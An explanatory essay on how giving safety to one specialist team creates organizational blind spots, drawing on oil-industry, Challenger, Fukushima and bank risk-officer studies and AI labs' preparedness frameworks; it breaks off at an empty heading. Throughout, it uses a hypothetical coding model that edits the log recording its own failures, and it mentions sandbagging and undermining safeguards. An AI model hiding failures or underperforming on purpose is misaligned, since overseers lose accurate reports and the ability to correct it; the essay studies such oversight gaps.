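# Organizational blind spots when one specialist team is responsible for safety

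## What does it mean for one team to own safety?

Most organizations that can do serious harm employ people whose main job is to find, assess or limit the risks the organization creates. Oil companies have safety departments, banks have risk and compliance officers, and AI companies have safety or preparedness teams. These people are the organization's safety function. Some organizations make that function responsible for safety everywhere (centralized responsibility), while others make each unit responsible for the safety of its own work (distributed responsibility). The choice may affect both which risks people notice and how well the organization handles the risks it knows about.

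Suppose an engineer at an AI company is testing a new coding model a week before its release. She notices that when a program the model wrote fails, the model sometimes edits the log file that records the failure. The safety team's remit is the list of risks it has to look for. That list covers a few severe dangers, which the company calls its "tracked categories", including help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. Editing a log doesn't fall under any of them. The engineer's own assignment is to make the model faster, so it isn't clear whether the log is her problem. She could file a bug report, write to the safety team, or assume that someone whose job it is has already seen it.

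Real engineers seem to define their responsibility fairly narrowly. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers for a 2023 study of how companies assemble AI systems from parts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes their finding that people take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. The study was about a supply chain rather than the departments of one company, so it applies to her case only by analogy.

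### Four powers

To own a risk is to be the party that must answer for it. That tells us little about what the owner can actually do, and a good deal of confusion about "safety teams" starts there. It helps to split ownership into four powers:

- The power to look: access to the model, the plant or the accounts, and the time to examine them.
- The power to raise a concern: a route by which a worry reaches someone who can act on it. Passing a concern upward in this way is called escalation.
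- The power to decide: authority to rule that a risk is acceptable, or to grant an exception to a rule.
- The power to stop work: authority to halt a launch, a training run or a maintenance job.

These powers can sit with four different people. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* (Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, 2020) describes an oil and gas company, studied in 2016 and 2017, where they were divided in roughly this way. Corporate safety staff wrote safety standards and audited the sites, while senior engineers in another division wrote the technical standards. But a site's own manager could approve a waiver, meaning permission to depart from a technical standard, and nobody had to consult the engineers who had written it.

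One episode at that company illustrates all four powers. To save time before maintenance shutdowns, crews practiced "hot bolting", which meant removing, cleaning and replacing the bolts of a pipe joint one by one while the joint was still under pressure. This raises the risk of a leak. Two senior leaders had asked the corporate safety department to look for bad practice during maintenance. The expert who led the study found that the company's hot-bolting procedure omitted important requirements of the relevant engineering standard, told the site leaders, and recommended an immediate halt. The expert could not order one. Since a halt would upset the maintenance schedule, the decision went up to the head of production and then to the director of the whole exploration and production business, and they stopped the practice despite the cost. Even the expert's power to investigate depended on senior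 leaders, who had asked to hear bad news.

A team can also be called the owner of safety but have little power over it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, which reports the views of twelve experts on responsible AI ("RAI"), includes a warning that a central team will have responsibility without authority unless the company spells out the team's decision rights.

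How to divide powers over safety is a current question for AI companies. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to check them again, and a board committee to receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found. The companies have until December 31 to form the internal teams, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord provides for a lot of checking and reporting, but none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, specifies who may halt a training run or a release.

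### Structures and reporting lines

Who holds the powers depends partly on the organization chart. Monteiro and colleagues treat centralization as the degree to which an organization concentrates decisions at the top rather than dispersing them.

In a centralized structure, specialists sit in technical departments that serve the rest of the organization but answer to head office, which makes the decisions. The known drawback is that decisions are slow because senior managers become overloaded. In a decentralized structure, each business unit has its own specialists, who work for the unit's manager. That manager is responsible for schedule, cost, production and safety, while head office provides general guidelines and goals. Big oil companies often work this way.

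A matrix is meant to combine some of both. The safety manager of a unit has two bosses, one who runs the unit and one who leads safety for the whole company. Some people have more. *How Things Get Done*, an article in the magazine of AIHA, an industrial hygiene association, describes a health and safety head who reports to three operational presidents. The two bosses are formally equal, but Monteiro and colleagues argue that they rarely stay equal in practice, because usually only one of them chooses the safety manager, sets the goals and judges the performance. The manager's pay depends on that judgment, which also leads the manager to want that boss's approval and to be recognized as a useful colleague.

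Organization charts show the difference by drawing a solid line to the boss who sets someone's goals and pay, and a dotted line to one who only advises or receives information. Monteiro and colleagues call this arrangement an "asymmetrical matrix" and think it is more common than the balanced kind.

In a matrix structure, the corporate safety department's influence depends on whom each site's safety manager primarily reports to. If that is the site manager, the corporate department becomes a group of advisers whom the site consults only when it chooses. If it is the head of safety, the safety manager has some protection from production pressure, and the secondary reporting line to the site means providing it with a service. BP adopted this second arrangement after its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico and gave the specialists the right to intervene in operations.

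The company that Monteiro and colleagues studied had its safety managers report directly to the site boss. In a similar reorganization at about the same time, it had its human resources managers report directly to head office. So the company knew how to make a function independent of the sites, but did this for human resources and not for safety.

Its head of health, safety and environment reported mainly to the director of corporate services, with a secondary reporting line to the chief executive. When one safety expert gave unwelcome advice, site staff sometimes asked an expert in a different department for another opinion, until the experts began meeting informally to keep their answers consistent.

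All of this comes from a single company, and the researchers started from the hypothesis that decentralization undermines safety. Their vocabulary is useful even if you reject that hypothesis. It also applies to a safety researcher on a product team at an AI company, where it matters who writes her performance review.

### How many people look, and how independent they are

Arguments about centralizing safety often confuse how many people are looking for risks with how independent those people are of whoever wants to ship the product, launch the rocket or keep the oil flowing.

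A company with a safety manager at every site may have plenty of people looking for problems, but they all depend on production bosses for good reviews. A small team at headquarters may be independent but see almost nothing. The oil company also had a version of this problem. Its corporate safety division had only one process safety expert who did technical work, and Monteiro and colleagues call that person's workload impossible.

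The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records to explain why the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in 1986. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) notes that the shuttle program's external safety regulators had the advantage of independence. But they inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious, so their independence didn't help them see more.

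An organization can ask everyone to look for safety problems and still keep safety decisions away from the people with a deadline. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, relays a similar proposal to give conflicting responsibilities to different entities and add oversight bodies. When someone says that a central team "works better", the benefit could have come from the team's being central or from its being independent, and those call for different reforms.

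### Blind spots and their three stages

A blind spot is a risk that goes unnoticed or unreported even though evidence of it was already available inside the organization. The term doesn't cover dangers that nobody could have detected, which result from bad luck or the limits of the science.

Evidence of a problem can go unseen, be seen but not passed on, or be passed on but not acted on. In the case of the engineer with the log file, nobody might look at the logs because no test covers them. She might look and find the edit strange, but say nothing because it isn't her area. Or she might report it and the safety team might write a memo, but the release goes ahead on schedule. This last failure is a blind spot only in a loose sense, since somebody in charge knew. From outside, though, all three look like a warning followed by an accident.

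These failures need different remedies. If nobody sees a problem, having more people look or giving the safety team a wider remit may help. If people see a problem but keep quiet, the organization needs better ways to escalate concerns and less fear of using them. None of this does much good when the person who receives the warning would rather launch. In that case, someone else needs the power to decide or to stop work.

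The Challenger launch is the standard example of a warning that reached decision-makers. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and that it was 36°F at liftoff. A similar claim was made recently about OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

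The years before Challenger are harder to classify. O-rings had been coming back damaged for a long time, and by Vaughan's account everyone involved knew it, but the doubt about them was not passed on. At the lowest level of NASA's pre-launch review, engineers argued all day over thick packets of charts. By the top level, the same material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had dropped out. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of labor and the reporting routes hide information, or its meaning, without anyone intending it. The three stages are a good way to sort cases, but some cases will fit more than one stage.

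### The trouble with hindsight

Blind spots look more obvious afterward than they were. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, tested this by giving students a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. Students who weren't told how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. A false ending had the same effect. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that outcome at 38%, compared with 21% among those told no ending.

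In all 24 such comparisons, people judged the reported outcome more likely, by about 11 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have foreseen.

This famous finding has not replicated consistently. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failed ones are from 2024 and 2025.

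Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports caution. Vaughan compared the official report on Challenger with the documents behind it and found that the investigators had misread several of them. According to the report, a NASA technician wrote in a 1977 memo that the booster design was "unacceptable". The technician had actually written that making no change to the design was unacceptable, and had listed changes that would fix it. The technician later helped to make them.

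When a contractor's engineer warned of "catastrophe" in 1985, his readers saw a routine classification, because at NASA the word was also the name of an official category for the effects of a part's failure. More than 700 of the shuttle's 60,000 parts were in the same category as the boosters. Damage reports came to seem routine too. After a flight came back with damage, engineers made a fix and several flights came back clean. When damage later became frequent, people got used to it.

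If the coding model later hides a serious failure from a customer, the edited logs will look like a clear warning. In the week before release, they were one oddity on a list of perhaps forty. To judge the decision fairly, investigators would need to see the rest of the list. They would also need to know about companies where someone dismissed an edited log and nothing happened, but those cases are rarely investigated.

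### The case for each side

People who want one specialist team to own safety argue that judging severe risks takes expertise and independence from whoever has promised a launch date. They add that when many people own a risk, in effect nobody is accountable for it. *No One to Blame* (2026) likewise argues that when several roles, teams or levels share responsibility in AI, it becomes impossible to identify anyone who must answer for a bad outcome.

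People who want to spread responsibility argue that whoever is closest to the work will notice a strange log file first, and that a few specialists cannot watch everything. A team with a list of risks may look only for those risks, and everyone else may stop looking because the team exists.

Few practitioners seem to want responsibility for safety to be fully centralized or fully distributed. On a panel that MIT Sloan Management Review convened with Boston Consulting Group, half of the members agreed that a single function should manage responsible AI, yet 11 of the 12 favored some mixture, typically a central team that sets standards and is accountable overall, while the units do the daily work. The company must still decide what the central team is responsible for. A team that covers every use of AI in the company becomes a bottleneck, but if it covers only recognized AI projects, the company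 gets worse at finding the risks in everything else.

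## Does a team's remit decide which risks it sees?

Suppose the engineer testing the coding model does write to the safety team about the edited log file. Long before she wrote, the team had turned its remit into a few categories of risk, built tests for each, chosen the scores that would trigger action, and designed the report for whoever approves the release. The team can still read her message, but any of these steps can exclude the log file.

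### From remit to report

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company handles severe risks, is a good example because it is public. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to test its models in several "tracked risk categories" and give each category a risk level before and after safeguards.

If a team's risk categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, someone has to decide which category covers a model that edits its own failure log. The model isn't attacking anyone's network, so it is easy to conclude that none of them applies.

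Testers design their tests around the risk categories. To measure cyber skill, for example, they might record whether a model can break into a practice network. If the model also alters a log along the way, the transcript will contain the evidence, but nobody is scoring for it. Testers can also miss risks within a category. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of models that can take in very long texts. Testers who worry about the biology a model learned in training may overlook what it can do with material a user gives it later.

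A test result then matters only if it crosses a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk and kept only "high" and "critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That is reasonable if the company would do nothing different at "medium". But a model's label no longer changes when its risk rises from low to medium, and someone might have wanted that early sign.

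The executive who approves the release sees a row for each category, with its level. The edited log has no row, so nothing shows the executive that there is a problem.

Nobody looks for a risk if no category or test covers it. Someone may also find evidence of a risk that goes no further because it falls below a threshold or is left out of the report.

### Two experiments on narrow search

All of this assumes that people who search for listed things see less of everything else. Two well-known experiments seem to disagree about that.

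The first study, in software engineering, was run by Porter, Votta and Basili with 48 graduate students and published in 1995. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* describes how Porter and Votta repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Teams of three read specifications, the documents that describe what a program must do. One specification, for a water-level monitor, had 42 known faults, and the other, for a car's cruise control, had 26. The researchers planted none of them. Each reviewer read alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to agree on a list of faults.

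Some teams got only a general classification of faults. In others, every member got the same general checklist, as was usual in industry. In the remaining teams, each reviewer got a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. One member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous ones.

Among the professionals, the teams with scenarios found 38% of the faults, against 21% for the other teams. Among the students, the figures were 51% and 35%. The general checklist didn't help. Professional teams that used it found about 16% of the faults, while those with only the classification found roughly a quarter, though each of these figures comes from only four inspections.

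Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered, so reviewers who used them could have missed many others. Among the students, though, scenario reviewers were better at finding the faults they had been told to look for and no worse than the others at finding the rest. The study of professionals reports only team totals and meeting results, so it doesn't show whether the narrow task made reviewers miss other faults. Even for the students, doing no worse than the others doesn't mean doing well, because the reviewers with general instructions missed most of the faults.

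Some findings were lost at the reporting step, in the team meetings. On average, 6.7% of the known faults were found by a professional working alone but never reached the team's list. The meetings turned up 5% that nobody had found before, so they produced no overall gain. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked some reviewers out of correct findings, and that others forgot what they had seen or couldn't reconstruct it. These losses occurred within a day or two, in teams of three that had no launch date to meet.

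In the second experiment, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look through CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't notice it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on another task.

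The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers five papers on radiology, some of which used findings that matter to a patient rather than a gorilla. In one such study, by Williams, Drew and colleagues (2021), 50 radiologists searched for lung nodules, and 66% of them missed a breast mass about nine centimeters across. When 30 other radiologists looked at the same case with instructions to search for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. The two groups took part in separate studies, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a gap that large is hard to explain away. This comparison also tests the effect of a remit more directly than the gorilla study by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, which had no group of radiologists with a broader task.

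The students lost nothing, probably because the faults outside their scenarios resembled the faults inside them, whereas a gorilla resembles nothing on a radiologist's list. A reviewer who is checking data types still reads the sentences, knows what a mistake in a specification looks like, and has a form for recording it.

The breast mass is an awkward middle case because radiologists know what one is. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, another review, points out that they learn to look for such "incidental findings" and may have specific search routines for them. They seldom find one by chance. An expert therefore has a second list of everything they were trained to check, which a narrow assignment may lead them to skip.

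The inspection study supports giving each member of a safety team a specific thing to look for, because "Tell us if you see anything dangerous" is a weak instruction. The radiology studies support also having someone else review the same material with a broader question. If a cyber specialist has scored 200 transcripts for hacking skill, that is poor evidence that the transcripts contain no edited logs. But both lines of research measured a few hours of individual work, so they don't show how a department behaves over several years.

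### The risks on TEPCO's list

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power for cooling at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliamentary inquiry, the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, found that a severe accident had never been on the list of risks TEPCO discussed in its central risk meetings. The company explained that nuclear safety was the job of the on-site plant department, so the central meetings weren't supposed to record that risk.

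According to the commission, the two risks considered at the central meetings were that the public might lose trust in the company over natural disasters and that the reactors might run less of the time.

TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), in which the company defends its record, explains how such a list came about. Each headquarters department, site and affiliate managed its own risks. The company defined a risk as a factor that hampered its management or business goals, so a meltdown counted as a risk only because it was bad for business. TEPCO listed the risks in a table, ranked them by impact and probability, and had a central Risk Management Committee review the most serious ones.

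TEPCO's nuclear division had a risk committee of its own. In October 2010, five months before the Fukushima disaster, the committee considered recent research on the Jogan tsunami, which struck the same coast in 869. It discussed the risk that the research would become accepted, in which case the authorities might revise their guidelines, the reactors might produce less, fuel costs might rise, and TEPCO would have to pay for extra defenses. The division did not consider the matter urgent.

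The division's risk table also contained the entry "incorporating severe accident measures into regulations". TEPCO says the worry was that such rules would be a formality and would not improve safety. Even so, it is remarkable that a division of a nuclear operator listed regulation against severe accidents as a risk.

TEPCO had a blind spot about tsunamis even though it had information about the risk. In 2008 its staff made a trial calculation in which a tsunami flooded part of the site to a height of 15.7 meters. The company says that its experts thought the assumptions unrealistic, and that no research institute had foreseen an earthquake of the size that came. But the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission says that both TEPCO and the regulator knew that water above the plant's ground level would cut all power. People had seen the risk, but the discussion was about its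 likely effect on costs.

Monteiro and colleagues use the case as evidence against decentralized safety, and they note that TEPCO afterward created an independent safety function that reports directly to the board. They have a point, because the plant was responsible for nuclear safety and the central risk meetings did not check on it. But TEPCO also had a central risk committee, and the central list left out the company's worst risk because another department was responsible for it. A product team can make the same mistake by leaving a danger off its list because headquarters has a safety department.

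Adding a line to a table would not by itself have led to a seawall being built. The commission also blamed cost cutting and a regulator that had become far too close to the industry.

### Tracked categories as a remit

An AI company's tracked categories play roughly the same role for its safety team as the risk table did for TEPCO's committee. OpenAI has changed its categories since 2023, so it is possible to see how risks are added and removed. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, concentrates on three tracked categories. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the changes and introduces "research categories", which are areas that could pose severe risks but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking.

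| Risk | First version (December 2023) | Second version (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| AI that acts autonomously | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication are research categories |
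| Deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") and undermining of safeguards | No category of their own | Research categories |

The criteria for including a risk matter as much as the list of risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives five criteria, all of which a capability has to meet: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

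The "measurable" requirement describes how good the tests are, while the other four describe the danger. It makes sense for a testing program, since testers can't set a threshold for something they can't measure. But a model that deliberately does badly on tests is hard to measure almost by definition. If executives or the public read the tracked categories as a list of the worst dangers, they will miss any that nobody has learned to test for.

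OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its safety framework drew the most attention. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks and that its list of changes was incomplete.

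OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (its guidelines for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may suit the problem better than a laboratory test. But the framework no longer sets a threshold for a model's persuasive ability, so a jump in that ability would not by itself trigger the framework's safeguards. TEPCO also left a risk off its central list because another department was handling it. Whether such an omission is harmless depends on how well the other department handles the risk, so someone at the center has to check.

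Companies can judge the same risk differently. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, five months after OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its own. Neither version of OpenAI's framework had a tracked category for sycophancy, the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

OpenAI's list is changing again. In May 2026 the company published a separate framework to show how it meets new Californian and European rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early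 evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks.

### How a risk gets onto the list

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, make a more basic criticism of these frameworks. They compare the frameworks with risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and find that AI companies have no systematic way of identifying risks and do not state how much risk they would accept.

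Under one proposal, a developer would start from published catalogs of AI risks and leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer would write down the reason for each omission. Internal and outside red teams would then explore the model without predefined categories, and anything serious they found would get its own full analysis.

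OpenAI's criteria keep a risk off the tracked list until it passes five tests, whereas the rule that Campos and colleagues propose would keep it on the list until someone can justify removing it. The edited log would be much more likely to be tracked under that rule, because not knowing how to measure a risk would no longer be a reason to leave it out.

Campos and colleagues base their criticism on reviews from 2024, before the second version of OpenAI's framework. The research categories answer part of it, since they cover risks that researchers are still working out how to test for. Because the criteria are published, the company also has to be clearer about what it excludes. But criteria can only sort risks that somebody has already suggested, so they don't supply the step that Campos and colleagues say is missing, which is suggesting new ones.

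The best argument for short lists of risks is that they let a team study each risk in depth, and Astra is a good example. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal tests over the previous few days had shown large advances, and that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the critical threshold, which required stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

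OpenAI would probably not give a persuasion risk the same treatment it gave cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, the company had tests, a definition of "critical" written in advance, and staff to run the tests and read the results. According to Constantin, the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company can't devote that much computing to every entry in a catalog of hundreds of risks, so under the rule that Campos and colleagues propose, someone would still have to decide which risks get serious work.

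People would not necessarily notice more without the list, either. The professional software reviewers who had general instructions missed at least three-quarters of the faults on average. If a risk is on nobody's list, perhaps nobody will look for it, and that seems a more realistic alternative to a narrow remit than everyone watching for everything.

Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, the edited log could fall into the research category for undermining safeguards. A researcher might then study it and try to build a test. But the framework sets no threshold for that category until the company makes it a tracked one, so the release can go ahead on schedule.

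## Do other people stop looking once a risk department exists?

The engineer who found the edited log file was probably not the only person testing the coding model. Some of her colleagues may have had failed runs too and never opened the logs, because checking a model for odd behavior sounded like the safety team's job. If so, setting up a safety team made the company less watchful, even though the team did nothing wrong.

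The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin use the term "organizational licensing" for when people police their own risks less because their organization has appointed a specialist to do it. The idea comes from moral licensing in psychology, in which people who have just done something good tend to feel freer to do something bad. Organizational licensing resembles diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others are present, but it requires a specialist who seems to have taken over the job.

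Most of the evidence is about banks. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, many US banks appointed a chief risk officer, an executive in charge of risk across the bank. Researchers can use public filings to see what those banks held and how they fared.

### Chief risk officers and risky derivatives

After a series of scandals, new US laws in the early 2000s pressed banks to manage risk better, and many banks responded by giving their risk experts executive positions. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied what happened next by examining the derivatives that the 157 largest US banks held between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to repay.

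According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivative: swaps, credit derivatives, and options traded privately rather than on an exchange. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer, so they weren't simply trading more of every kind of derivative.

JPMorgan is the most striking example. The assets underlying its credit derivatives were worth more than 20 times as much in 2008 as in 2002, the year it promoted a chief risk officer. The dollar amounts in the university's account look a thousand times too small, but that would not change the ratio. One bank's growth is weak evidence, though, because holdings of new derivatives were rising rapidly across the industry.

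Pernell, Jung and Dobbin propose two causes, licensing and the risk experts' own agenda. Risk managers had gained influence during the banking troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people worried about insolvency. Pernell told Newswise that they then "rebranded themselves". Instead of promising to reduce risk, they began promising more profit for the risk a bank took. In this view, a wide safety margin wasted shareholders' money, and derivatives were a tool for bringing a bank right up to its limits.

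Once a senior executive was in charge of risk, trading desk managers could assume that somebody else was handling it and would have had less reason to question their own positions, an effect called organizational licensing.

Records of the derivatives banks held after appointing a risk officer don't show what the officer recommended or whether a desk manager stopped checking, so both causes are inferences. In their abstract, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin write only that they "suggest" them. The pattern of purchases doesn't favor either cause. An officer who believed in the new instruments would have encouraged those and left futures alone, but traders who had relaxed about risk would also have had little reason to buy more futures.

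The remedy depends on which cause was responsible. A bank could hire a more cautious officer if the problem was the officers' agenda, but if it was licensing, even an excellent officer would make the trading desks less careful. To distinguish the two, researchers would need data from the desks, such as how often managers cut a risky position without being told to, before and after a risk officer is appointed.

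Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis, but they had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wonders whether Canadian officers had a different agenda, or whether chief executives and investors kept them in line. If appointing a risk officer were enough to make everyone else relax, the same should have happened in Canada. This is weak evidence against licensing as an automatic effect, since the two countries' banks differed in many other ways.

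The order of events could also be the reverse of what the study proposes, because a bank that intends to trade a lot of complicated derivatives has good reason to hire someone to oversee them.

### Stronger risk functions and smaller losses

The best-known evidence in favor of risk departments comes from two finance professors. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how strong and independent the risk function was at 72 US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They combined six facts about each bank into a single index:

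- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid people at the bank
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average bank's

The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the sample. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. For a bank with average tail risk, that means an average loss of 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. The effect is modest but useful for a bank that has borrowed most of its money.

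This does not necessarily contradict the study of derivatives, because Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant link between a bank's index before the crisis and its derivatives trading during it. A 2010 version of their paper reported that banks with stronger risk functions traded fewer derivatives and held fewer risky mortgage securities. In the later version, neither link is significant once they allow for the outsized holdings of the very largest banks. They also found that banks with larger derivatives operations tended to have stronger risk functions the following year, as you would expect if trading leads banks to hire risk officers.

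The main difficulty is selection. A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well, in which case the officer's status would be a symptom of caution. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks with the worst losses that year had weaker risk functions over the next decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Apparently some banks are persistently more willing to take risks.

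To get around the problem, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, so that any lasting attitude to risk would cancel out. This comparison produced the 13.2% figure. They also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, a change that the bank's own attitude could hardly have caused. The predicted index was still linked to lower tail risk. Even so, they think it is very difficult to rule out that a bank sometimes becomes more cautious, and then cuts its risks and promotes its risk officer at the same time.

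It is also unclear which part of the index matters. Neither of the two simpler measures tested in its place, the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee, had a significant link to tail risk within the same bank over time. The study therefore doesn't show that a board could reduce tail risk by raising its risk officer's salary.

### When the law requires a risk department

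The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the crisis, comes closer to an experiment because it imposed risk functions on banks that hadn't chosen them. The act and its rules required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used this law to study 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Their main comparison covered 52 banks above the $10 billion line, 14 of which had no risk committee when the law passed. If committees make banks safer, those 14 should have become safer relative to the 38 that already had one. Risk, measured by how much the share price moved from day to day, fell in both groups as the crisis passed,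 but it fell no more at the 14 banks that had to add a committee than at the other 38.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared 4 banks without a chief risk officer with 19 that already had one. Risk at the 4 banks rose relative to the 19, by an amount equal to 23% of the typical bank's risk. This is weak evidence that risk officers make banks riskier. The 19 banks had been hit harder in the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterward, and the result disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. With only 4 banks, one unusual case could also have changed the result.

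They also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion line, which should be similar except for the legal requirement. The committee again made no detectable difference. Too few banks were near the $50 billion line to run the same test for risk officers.

The study later appeared in a journal as *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, with the same conclusion. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports the results of 120 statistical tests on data up to 2018. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction, so the 3% is very weak evidence of lower risk. The 14% is harder to attribute to chance, although many of the tests reuse the same few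 banks.

The researchers also estimated banks' attention to risk by counting how often the word "risk" appeared in their annual filings. The average rose from 170 times in 2005 to 322 in 2015. Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers, reports that this increase was unrelated to the new committees and officers that some banks had to add. Word counts are a crude measure of attention, since lawyers write much of the text, but these show no sign that the requirement made banks either more alert or more complacent.

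In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) compared large banks that chose to set up a risk committee before 2010 with those that did so later, when the law required it. They found no reduction in risk among the later group. The early adopters had lower tail risk, though their share prices were more volatile overall. Expertise also seemed to matter. Among early adopters, a committee with risk or finance backgrounds among half its members, rather than none, was associated with bad loans that were lower by 0.25% of assets. This is a large difference, since bad loans averaged 0.5% of assets at banks with a committee.

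Selection is a problem here too, because a board that voluntarily sets up an expert committee is probably a careful one. And during the crisis, large banks that had a committee in 2006 did no better than those that didn't.

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees. The chairs described themselves as active monitors who gather their own information, for instance by talking to the chief risk officer without the chief executive present, though people rarely describe themselves as passive. They rated how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. They also estimated that regulatory matters took up 54% of their meeting time on average, which leaves less time for risks that regulators haven't raised.

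Stulz and colleagues suggest that one reason some banks hesitate to set up a board risk committee is that directors who aren't on it might lose interest in risk. This would be organizational licensing at the board level, but they did not measure whether it happens.

### How all of these findings could be true

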